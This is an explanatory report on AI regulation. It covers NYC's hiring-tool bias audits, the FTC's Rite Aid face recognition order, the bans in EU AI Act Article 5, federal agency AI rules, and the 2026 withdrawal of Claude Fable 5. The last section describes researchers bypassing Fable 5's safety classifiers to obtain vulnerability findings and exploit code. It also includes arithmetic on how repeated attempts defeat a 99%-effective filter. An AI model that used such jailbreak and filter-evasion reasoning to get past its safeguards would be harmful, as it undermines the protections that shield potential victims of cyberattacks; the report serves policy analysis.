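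The median can also hide a disparity among the highest scorers. Suppose a tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each score above the median, so the audit's ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and 16 of them are men, the selection rate is 4% for women and 16% for men. The ratio between those rates is 0.25, but the audit does not include it.

A single selection can sharply change the ratio for a small group. In one of the DCWP's worked examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.789. One more selection would have raised it to about 0.90. The rule lets an auditor leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which avoids erratic figures but means the audits often contain no ratio for Indigenous applicants. The audit also doesn't have to cover age, disability or pregnancy.

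Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. In 83% of them, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Auditors leave these applicants out of the ratios, which can change the result. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, for a ratio of 0.90, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women the tool rejected, the true ratio would be 0.60.

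Gerchick and colleagues applied this extreme assumption to the audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing people had the same mix of race and sex as everyone else, the share fell to 28%. Even the lower figure leaves a lot of doubt about audits that appear to show no problem. The researchers suggest reporting this range next to each ratio, and also calculating how applicants who withheld their details fared, which an auditor could do with existing records.

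An employer can also rely on an audit that includes hardly any data on its own applicants, because the rule lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Gerchick and colleagues think JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies probably posted results from the same analyses of tools by the vendor HireVue. Pooling gives the auditor a larger sample, but employers set different cut-off scores, so a tool that produces equal results across the pool can still produce unequal ones at a particular company.

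If there isn't enough real data, an auditor may use test data, and the city sets no standards for that data. Some audits used scores from a random-number generator. Random scores usually come out about equal for large groups, so such an audit would reveal nothing about the tool.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested whether a job seeker could find these audits. In October and November 2023, 155 trained students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The sample came mostly from companies that had hired Cornell University graduates, so it represents professional jobs better than shop or warehouse work.

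| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The 95% of these employers with no audit found did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used a covered tool, and some may have sent their notices by e-mail, which the law allows. Others may have hidden an audit deep in their websites or decided not to publish it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a breach.

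The problem comes from how the city defined "substantially". A tool is covered if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If two companies rent the same CV-scoring software, one might interview whoever scores highest, while the other gives the score 30% of the weight and a manager's opinion and a work sample 35% each. Only the first company needs an audit, although the software may be equally unfair to applicants at both.

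Each employer decides whether the law covers it. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. They may be right, but this can be hard to check because the weight a manager gives to a score may not be written down anywhere. In the Uber drivers' case, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal demanded evidence that employees had influenced the outcome, but an employer in New York does not have to file evidence to claim that its managers did.

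Wright and colleagues would base coverage on what the tool does, so that any system that scores or ranks job seekers would need an audit, however the employer uses it. Some tools that have little effect on hiring would then need audits, but outsiders could tell which employers had to publish one. A less burdensome fix would be to require employers that use such a tool but consider it exempt to file a short public statement explaining why.

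The published audits mostly look good. Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. In a later and larger collection, Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. The findings differ less than they seem to, because one audit can contain more than 20 ratios and a single low ratio puts it in the 53%. Neither collection represents hiring tools in general, since both contain only audits that someone chose to publish.

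### The state checks the city's checks

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits government agencies, published a review concluding that the DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 was ineffective. The DCWP had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The DCWP had not used its enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations.

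Timko and Schmidt, whose firm, DCI Consulting Group, performs such audits, write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 cases concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies posted the results. An official could check most of these points by comparing a company's web page with the rule, so the software's opacity does not explain why the city missed them.

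The 32 companies were also unusually cooperative. They came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. The comparison therefore shows how well the city checked employers that had published audits, and leaves out those that had not.

The city relied on complaints for those, and the complaint system hardly worked. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's telephone line for public services, and 75% of them never reached the DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The DCWP received very few real complaints and did not look into why.

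A working hotline would probably not have brought in many more complaints. The DCWP asks people to name the tool and explain the suspected violation, but an applicant whose employer posts no notice may not know that a tool was used. This law needs an agency that looks for violations, because the people it protects can't easily notice them. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the DCWP no power to do this, but the Comptroller concluded that the DCWP could investigate without a complaint and rarely did.

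The DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. The point about resources may be fair, but the lack of evidence is a weak argument, because an agency that misroutes complaints and misses problems in published audits would see little evidence even if violations were common.

It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office and monitor whether companies renew their audits each year. But it declined to study why so few people complain or to look for violations that nobody has complained about. It also declined to fully investigate the 17 potential violations the Comptroller had found, so nobody has established how many were real.

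There is little sign of tougher enforcement so far in 2026. In June, National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still said only that enforcement could get tougher if the DCWP carried out the recommendations. Meanwhile, New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study and a public report on how automated employment tools affect employees.

### Who pays the auditor, and what a bad result costs

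An auditor is not independent under the rule if it helped develop, distribute or use the tool, works for the employer or vendor, or has a financial interest in either. The audit fee evidently doesn't count as a financial interest, since otherwise no paid auditor could qualify. The employer chooses the auditor, and DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the city's official guidance, confirms there is no list of approved auditors. The vendor may also commission an audit of its own tool and collect the data for that audit.

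An auditor that reports low ratios may therefore lose that client and possibly the vendor's other customers. Nobody has shown that auditors have falsified results under this law, but Wright and colleagues cite research on pollution control that found that both companies and their outside auditors had reported false data. Auditors also have considerable legitimate discretion. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the city largely lets auditors decide how to access the algorithm, which evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

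Employers have even less incentive to publish an audit when the result is bad. Local Law 144 doesn't require them to fix or stop using a tool with a low ratio, but other laws prohibit discrimination, and the published ratio could help a rejected applicant sue. An employer that doesn't publish the audit risks a city fine of up to $1,500 a day, or $547,500 over a year for one continuous violation. But the city rarely enforces the fine, and a large discrimination case could cost much more. Lawyers may reasonably advise an employer that breaking the audit law is safer.

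There is some evidence that employers withhold audit results. In interviews that Wright and colleagues cite, several audit firms said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. One employer took down an audit that had shown ratios below 0.8 in two categories. It did not answer the researchers' questions, and it may have removed the audit because it had stopped using the tool.

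A New York State law signed on 19 December 2025 expressly lets people base a claim on a practice's discriminatory effect, without proving intent. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that the federal government, by contrast, has told its agencies to give such claims low priority. An employer with a low impact ratio is therefore less likely to face federal enforcement but has a clearer risk of a claim under state law.

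The city could give employers temporary protection from lawsuits if they publish a bad result and promptly correct the tool. Employers would then publish more bad results, but applicants whom the tool had already wrongly rejected would lose a remedy. Making it more expensive to hide an audit than to publish it seems fairer, but the city would first have to find the missing audits.

The law may still have done some good that doesn't show up in these figures. One company told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City because of the law. Whether its applicants are better off depends on how biased its human recruiters are, which the law doesn't require anyone to measure.

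### Later laws on audits and auditors

Connecticut's SB5, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on New York's law but requires employers to disclose their tools rather than audit them. Employers would no longer have a bad audit to hide, but applicants would not find out how a tool treats people like them.

Illinois and California keep the audit but change other parts of New York's approach. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the biggest companies building the most advanced AI models, from 2028. It puts the duty on the company that holds the model, whereas New York puts it on an employer that may only rent one. Outsiders should also find it easier to check whether the Illinois law covers a company, since coverage depends on what the company builds and how large it is rather than on how much weight a manager gives a score.

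SB 315 is aimed at frontier models and would not fill the gap in audits of ordinary hiring software. Its auditors will also have a harder job than New York's, because there is no agreed measure of a frontier model's safety comparable to the impact ratio. They will have to rely more on judgement, so it will matter more who chooses them. If developers choose and pay their own auditors, SB 315 will share New York's main conflict of interest.

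California's AB 1405 provides for a register of AI auditors. New York has no official list, and a register would help with the few audits whose auditor Gerchick and colleagues could not identify. It would improve the quality of audits only if the state can remove auditors who do poor work, which requires someone to re-check a sample of audits, as the Comptroller's staff did. A register also doesn't stop a company from choosing the most lenient auditor on it. A regulator could prevent that by assigning auditors from the register and paying them from a fee shared by all covered companies, so that no auditor would lose a client by reporting a low ratio.

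## Rite Aid's face recognition and other bans on a use

A ban on a use forbids a system for one purpose or in one setting without restricting its other uses. California, for example, barred Waymo's robotaxis from freeways. Local Law 144, by contrast, lets an employer keep using hiring software even after an audit shows that it rejects far more women than men.

Authorities can ban a use of AI without examining the model itself, in at least three ways. A regulator can punish one company for leaving out safeguards, as the US government did with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. Lawmakers can write a list of forbidden practices, as the EU did in Article 5 of the AI Act. Or a government can allow a system to run only if its user has taken certain precautions, as the White House did for federal agencies in April 2025.

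### How Rite Aid accused the wrong people

According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 to spot suspected shoplifters. The FTC's complaint (2023) describes how the system worked and where it failed. Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations. In a statement that Supermarket News published, the company rejected them and called the system a pilot in a limited number of stores.

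Two outside vendors supplied the face recognition software. Rite Aid built a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of people, using pictures from security cameras, employees' phones and occasionally the police or the news. The software compared every customer's face with the watchlist and gave each possible match a confidence score. If the score passed a threshold, an employee received a phone alert with both pictures and an instruction. For most people on the list, the instruction was to approach them, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused. The alert usually left out the score, so the employee could not tell a strong match from a marginal one.

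Even a very accurate matcher makes many mistakes when it searches a long list. Suppose a store has 1,000 customers a day and a watchlist of 20,000 faces (these numbers are invented). The software makes 20 million comparisons a day, and if one in a million produces a false match, the store gets 20 false alerts daily. If the software searched only for the 100 people nearby stores had added, the store would get about one false alert every ten days.

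Rite Aid's system sent alerts about people whom stores on the other side of the country had enrolled. Poor pictures made the problem worse. One vendor had warned that picture quality was extremely important, and Rite Aid had written standards for lighting and camera angle, but its staff regularly ignored them. The company had also trained its security employees to "push for as many enrollments as possible".

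Rite Aid held plenty of evidence that the matches were unreliable.

| What the company's data contained | What it implied |
|---|---|
| One watchlist entry set off over 900 alerts in five days, in more than 130 stores | Nearly all of those alerts were false |
| An entry made in the Bronx set off over 1,000 alerts, more than 99% of them in or near Los Angeles | The picture was useless and should have come off the list |
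| Staff recorded no outcome for about two thirds of alerts | Nobody could calculate the error rate |
| Most entries had no name | Staff could not check who the person was |
| Alerts were more likely to have low scores in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group | Customers there probably faced more false accusations |

An employee could have found all of this with a spreadsheet, and access to the vendors' code would have added little. But Rite Aid had never asked either vendor for test results, even though the first vendor's contract disclaimed any responsibility for misidentification. Rite Aid ran a trial in a few stores but didn't count the false alerts. It trained employees for an hour or two, mostly on how to use the app.

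Employees could catch mistakes by comparing the two pictures in each alert. In one case they called the police and asked a Black woman to leave before realising that the watchlist picture showed, in their words, "a white lady with blonde hair". In another, they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. Allegheny County's hotline staff often reduced the effect of a bad score, but Rite Aid's employees frequently went beyond the instructions in the alerts. When the instruction was only to observe a customer or offer service, they recorded asking the customer to leave more often than they recorded observing.

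Customers could hardly challenge a match, because Rite Aid did not tell them about the system and instructed its employees to keep it secret. Some complained anyway about how staff had treated them. Connecting those complaints to thousands of false alerts required a regulator with the power to demand the company's data.

### What the order requires

The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars Rite Aid from using face recognition in its stores or on its retail websites for five years. A federal judge signed the court's part of the settlement on 23 February 2024 (FTC, *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief*, 2024).

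The order also sets requirements for any face recognition after the ban ends. The same requirements apply to other biometric surveillance, such as software that recognises voices or the way people walk, even during the ban. Rite Aid must test such a system before use and every year afterwards, under conditions like those in its stores, and measure whether errors vary by race, sex, age or disability. It must review the watchlist at least monthly and delete any picture linked to two or more wrong results, a rule that would have removed the Bronx entry. It must generally notify people in writing when it puts them on a watchlist or takes harmful action against them because of a match, and must investigate their complaints.

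Rite Aid may not use the system unless it has reliable scientific evidence that the system is likely to be accurate. It must also stop using it if there is reason to believe that errors could cause substantial harm and the company cannot fix the problem in time. Both duties put the burden of proof on Rite Aid.

The FTC argued that Rite Aid had used face recognition without reasonable care, not that stores may never use it. Lack of care is much easier to prove, because missing test results and untrained employees are facts about the company. A competitor that tested its system properly could still use face recognition. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, welcomed the settlement but wrote in *FTC Targets Rite Aid’s Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium* (2023) that such surveillance can be harmful in any context. The objection is fair, because even with a perfectly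 accurate system, stores would expel people whom an employee had once suspected of something, although the order does require a reasonable basis for adding anyone to the list.

It is hard to say whether the ban prevented anything. Rite Aid had stopped using the technology more than three years before the settlement. It closed its last 89 stores in October 2025 (Bacon, 2025, *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business*). Any benefit would have to come from other retailers that read the complaint and tested their own systems.

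### Checking that a model is gone

Rite Aid also had 45 days to delete the pictures and videos it had used with face recognition, along with any data, models or algorithms derived from them even in part. It had to confirm the deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. Within 60 days, it had to tell any outside companies that had received the material that they must delete it too, and ask them for written confirmation. This requirement excluded government bodies, so the police could keep pictures that stores had given them.

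The FTC includes models in such orders because a company can keep benefiting from data through a model trained on it, even after deleting the data. Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* traces the remedy, often called algorithmic disgorgement, to the case against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that exploited Facebook users' data. The FTC then used it against Everalbum, a photo storage app that had kept the pictures of people who closed their accounts. According to Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm*, Everalbum had to delete both the improperly obtained pictures and the models it had developed with them.

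In discussing that order, the technology blog Pixel Envy asked how the company could remove former users' pictures from a model that served everyone, if those pictures had helped train it. The reliable way is to delete the whole model and train another without them. That is affordable for a small face recogniser but could be ruinous for a very large model, so the severity of the remedy depends a lot on what the company has built.

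Verifying the deletion is harder still, because a copy on a backup drive can go unnoticed. In 2014 a company called Clarifai obtained about three million user photos from the dating site OkCupid and used them to train face recognition models. CNA's *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny*, a Reuters report, says that in April 2026 Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the data, and told a member of Congress that it had deleted any models trained on them. Clarifai did not answer questions about how many models there had been or how long it had used them. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) notes that nobody knows whether the models survive elsewhere, for example through licensing or in later models derived from them.

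Without a list of the models, an outsider cannot check Clarifai's statement, though the company may well have deleted everything. A regulator that wants to verify a deletion should demand such a list beforehand, including the training data and any earlier model that went into each version. It could then look for those versions in backups and in products that customers still run. Naming particular files would also make a sworn statement more useful, because a single surviving copy would prove it false.

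The FTC has become less keen on making companies delete data and algorithms. In 2023 one of its officials called this remedy a "significant part" of the agency's AI enforcement strategy, a phrase quoted in IAPP's *Algorithm disgorgement 'significant part' of FTC's AI enforcement strategy* and still used by Mintz (2024). On 30 March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador said that people regard such deletion as among "the more extreme measures", but that all options remained available. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) notes that neither the FTC's settlement with OkCupid, announced the same day, nor an earlier $10 million settlement with Disney required any deletion. The OkCupid settlement therefore did not require whatever deletion Clarifai carried out.

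The agency still orders companies to delete data. Mealey's' *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026) reports a June order requiring a hacked company to delete data it had no need to keep. The aim there is to protect people against the next breach, not to take away a model built on their data.

### Article 5 and the wording of a forbidden practice

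The FTC had to show what one company had done wrong, whereas Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain practices in advance for everyone. The bans depend on what a system is for and what it does, regardless of how it works inside.

One entry bars police from using live face recognition in places open to the public, with exceptions such as looking for a kidnapping victim or preventing a terrorist attack. The ban does not cover a store that runs the same software to protect its own stock, so a European Rite Aid would instead have been subject to the GDPR's limits on biometric data. If the store searched on behalf of the police, the ban would apply. The Act's definition of "real-time" includes short delays, so that police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few minutes, but it does not specify how long a short delay can be.

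The newest bans, on generating child sexual abuse material and non-consensual sexual images, apply from 2 December 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that the ban on sexual images covers only realistic material showing an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that this ban applies to selling, putting into service and using a system that generates such images.

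A ban is easy to enforce against an app whose purpose is to undress people in photographs, because an authority can often prove that purpose from the app's own advertising. With a general image generator, the authority has to show that the forbidden output is foreseeable and reproducible, and that the developer lacks what Paul Weiss calls "reasonable and adequate safety measures".

The word "reproducible" could cause trouble when failures are rare. Suppose a request gets past a generator's filter once in 200 attempts. An inspector who tries it 20 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures, yet a million attempts by users would produce about 5,000 illegal images. The developer could truthfully report that its filter blocks 99.5% of attempts. An authority therefore needs to decide how many attempts a test should include and how many failures are too many, and both decisions should take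 into account the number of users.

Companies could exploit other words in the ban too. A company might give its images a slightly painted look and argue that they are not "realistic", or alter a face just enough to dispute that the person is "identifiable". A sensible authority would ask whether the victim's classmates or colleagues recognise her. The consent requirement is easy to satisfy on paper. An app can ask users to tick a box saying that the person pictured agreed, but this is no evidence that she did.

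Fines for breaching Article 5 can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the summer's amendment gave the AI Office, the European Commission's own AI regulator, a larger role in enforcing the Act. The bans on sexual images are too new for enforcement to have settled what any of their terms mean.

### Comply within a year, or stop

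The Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued Memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The memorandum applies to "high-impact" AI. *Accelerating Federal AI* (Jordan, 2025) explains that a system is high-impact if its output is a "principal basis" for decisions that can materially affect matters such as a person's rights or safety.

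Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put minimum practices in place for these systems. They must test a system before deployment, assess its likely impact, monitor it for harm while it is running, and train its operators. *A New Playbook for Federal AI Risk and Regulation* (aiforlawyers) also lists human oversight and a timely remedy or appeal for anyone harmed by a decision. If a system does not comply, the agency must suspend it until it does. If the agency cannot properly reduce the risk, it must stop using the system altogether.

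This makes the overseer's job much easier. The FTC had to gather thousands of alerts to show that Rite Aid's system was unreliable. Under the memorandum, the lack of a test is itself a reason to stop using a system, so Rite Aid's program would have failed the requirement before it was used on any customers.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of the practices. According to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, a law firm's summary, the agency must publish each waiver, track it centrally and report it to OMB. Publication is a safeguard because it lets journalists and courts ask why a system did not need testing. But the memorandum also makes that officer responsible for promoting AI within the agency, so the officer may be deciding whether to excuse a system they wanted.

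When the deadline passed, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Some had met the requirements and others had not finished. Some had reclassified systems so that they no longer counted as high-impact, and a few seemed to have missed the deadline entirely.

Reclassification may be the bigger weakness, because a reclassified system needs no waiver and so avoids the public explanation that comes with one. Suppose an agency uses a model to rank disability claims by likelihood of fraud. It could argue that the examiner's assessment is the principal basis for refusing a claim, and that the model only determines which claims the examiner sees first. That might be true, but the agency could make the same argument if the examiner refused nearly every claim at the top of the list. New York's employers can avoid bias audits with much the same argument. OMB could respond as the Amsterdam Court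 of Appeal did to Uber, by asking for evidence that people affect the outcome.

The missed deadlines also show that a memorandum cannot switch off a system the way a circuit breaker halts trading on a stock market. If an agency does nothing, its system keeps running, so "stop by default" works only if somebody checks the day after the deadline.

### The case against bans

The FTC has abandoned one of its own bans on a use. Rytr, an AI writing service, offered a tool for drafting customer reviews, and some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews with it. According to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*, the FTC argued that the tool had "no or de minimis legitimate use", and an order of December 2024 barred Rytr from offering any such service. The commissioners had split 3–2 over the case. According to Mondaq's *Emerging Federal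 AI Strategy*, one dissenter pointed out that the FTC had not alleged that any user had posted a draft review.

In December 2025 the FTC set aside the Rytr order. It said that the original complaint did not meet the law's requirements and that the order "unduly burdens" AI innovation (Bensur, 2026, *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order*). It also observed that almost all tools have both legal and illegal uses (quoted in Mondaq, *The FTC enters new chapter in its approach to artificial intelligence*). For example, someone who writes poorly may want help describing a restaurant she really visited, and the ban blocked that use along with the fraudulent ones.

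The dissenters had a point about the evidence, since the FTC could have looked for posted reviews before banning the tool. But having some lawful use cannot always be enough to protect a tool from a ban, because an app that makes fake nude images of strangers may have a few lawful users too. The decision should depend on how much honest use a ban would prevent and how bad the harm is. Rite Aid could not make much of a case for its system's benefits, because it recorded no outcome for two thirds of its alerts and so had little evidence of how many thieves it caught.

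Bans can also push people towards something worse. A store without face recognition may go back to relying on a guard's memory and blurry photographs, which could be just as biased and leave no data for a regulator to examine. The Rite Aid order's testing and notice rules cover other biometric surveillance, but not a guard working this way. For sexual images, the likely substitute is free software on a home computer. The AI Act does not impose a deployer's duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so other laws have to deal with a teenager who makes such an image of a classmate. Removing the easy apps should still help, because many people who would download an app would never install and configure a model themselves.

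Vagueness is another problem, because a cautious company may give up uses that the law was never meant to reach. Mondaq's *The FTC walks back its Rytr enforcement action* warns that sweeping prohibitions can shut down whole categories of lawful activity. During the negotiations over the AI Act's amendment, Finland opposed adding new bans because they could delay the law and leave companies with too little notice, according to comments that the Council of the EU circulated. Precise wording would reduce the uncertainty, but it also makes evasion easier, as the ban on "realistic" images shows. Authorities can reduce both problems by publishing test methods and worked examples, and by adding new ones when companies find a way around the existing ones.

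Some bans avoid much of this difficulty by restricting something easy to observe. In May 2026 the FTC finalised a settlement that bars the data broker Kochava from selling or sharing sensitive location data unless the person consents and the data are used to provide a service they requested, as the Yale Journal on Regulation describes. An investigator can check compliance against sales records and consent forms. Banning one use of a general-purpose model is much harder, because the same model that writes fake reviews also writes contracts and computer code. If its developer cannot reliably block one use, a government may remove all of them, as an order did with Claude Fable 5.

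## Claude Fable 5: a government order that withdrew a frontier model

On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5, a language model that the AI company Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic could not quickly tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched the model off for everyone. The controls lasted 18 days. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) calls this the first time the United States had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

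Fable 5 was a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable any company had built. The government could stop it without understanding how it worked, but judging whether the government should have done so was much harder for anyone else.

### One model under two names

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. It is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic offered Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to vetted organisations that would use it to repair their own systems. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check for dangerous requests and answers. When a classifier blocks a cybersecurity request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

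The safety of the public version therefore depended on the filters. Uren points out in *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence* (2026) that a universal jailbreak, a trick that bypasses the filters for a wide range of requests, would give any Fable 5 user the abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that internal and outside testers spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards before the launch. None had found a universal jailbreak, though the company expected someone eventually would.

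| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells the Treasury Secretary that Amazon's researchers have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | By Anthropic's account, officials give it 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposes export controls |
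| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
| 26 June | The Commerce Department lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a stricter filter |

The administration and Anthropic disagree about the hours before the letter. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours that morning trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said the 1 p.m. call gave no details of the threat. Both accounts could be true, since officials may have asked repeatedly without explaining why. David Sacks, a White House adviser, says the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused.

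### How an export licence became a worldwide shutdown

Lutnick's letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Export controls usually restrict which goods and technology may leave a country, but US law also treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. The order therefore covered a French engineer in California as well as a bank in Paris. It also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein observes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that some of them might have been needed to fix the fault.

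The letter did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but it restricted access by nationality, which Anthropic had no means of checking. It threatened criminal and civil penalties for mistakes. California's freeway ban on driverless Waymos was easier to obey because a car's software can detect when it is on a freeway, whereas a chatbot's operator generally doesn't know its users' nationality. An order's scope in practice depends on what its recipient can distinguish, so this one reached much further than its text.

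The shutdown was mechanically simple, though, because customers reached Fable 5 through servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners ran, so the company could stop every request. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, but control of the servers was enough in this case. An order like Lutnick's would not work for an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and run, because it could not recall copies that people had already downloaded. Uren thinks it somewhat likely that open-weight models will match Mythos 5 within a year or two.

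### What the government had seen

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models on the market could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight other models the company tested could write the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who was shown the researchers' report by Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. More than 120 security and technology professionals signed an open letter against the order, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*.

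Digital Today reports that officials had the National Security Agency (NSA) review Amazon's findings and judged the evidence sufficient. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the department's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

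The letter described a kind of risk but gave no evidence for it. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, says Lutnick feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Nolan cites a report by the news site Semafor that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

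Both sides may have been describing the same test accurately. Anthropic sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. A trick that only gets one of those probably harmless requests through has bypassed the filter without reaching the dangerous material it is meant to protect. Anthropic says Amazon found this kind of trick. An official could reply that if Amazon found an unexpected gap within three days of the launch, other people would probably find more, and some might be worse. That reply is reasonable, but its strength depends on how hard Amazon's researchers had to work and how many other methods they tried that failed.

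Anthropic has since proposed a way to grade such findings, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond tools that already exist
- how many different tasks it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people could discover it

An agreed scale would have given officials and Anthropic something more specific to argue about on 12 June. But as every company's models improve, the same jailbreak will score lower on the scale's first measure each year because more tools can match it, even if the attacks it makes possible remain just as harmful.

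The report also doesn't explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Amazon had bypassed the filters on Fable 5, while Mythos 5 was open only to vetted partners and was supposed to answer security questions. An earlier dispute is a more likely reason. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations for an earlier Mythos model, and that Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The government may therefore have used one letter to address its concerns about both who could use Mythos and whether Fable's filters would hold.

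### The stricter filter and its cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier against the technique in Amazon's report. It says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker would need. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 users' data for 30 days, partly to detect jailbreaks, and a hundred attempts from one account should stand out.

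The 99% figure applies only to the technique that Amazon had already found. Replaying a known failure reveals little about the next one, a difficulty Waymo's engineers also had with closed freeway lanes. More useful evidence comes from CAISI, whose researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agree that both are "extraordinarily strong". If that account is accurate, it undermines the idea that Fable 5's original protection was reckless, although a strong filter can still have a gap worth fixing. The Commerce Department said less in its own letters. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that the department cited an updated evaluation of the risk that the models would end up in the wrong hands.

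The new filter also blocks more harmless coding requests. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Fable 5's Visible Fallback Is Live* reports Anthropic's early figure that the original filter intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic's 30 June announcement gives no figure for the increase, so the following numbers are invented to illustrate the tradeoff. Suppose that 100 of a million daily sessions are attempted attacks. The old filter catches 95 of them and wrongly interrupts 3% of the harmless sessions, while the new one catches 99 and wrongly interrupts 5%. The change stops four more attacks a day and interrupts about 20,000 more harmless sessions, or 5,000 for each extra attack stopped. This might be worthwhile if one of the four attacks would have shut down a hospital, but not if all four could have been carried out with a different model.

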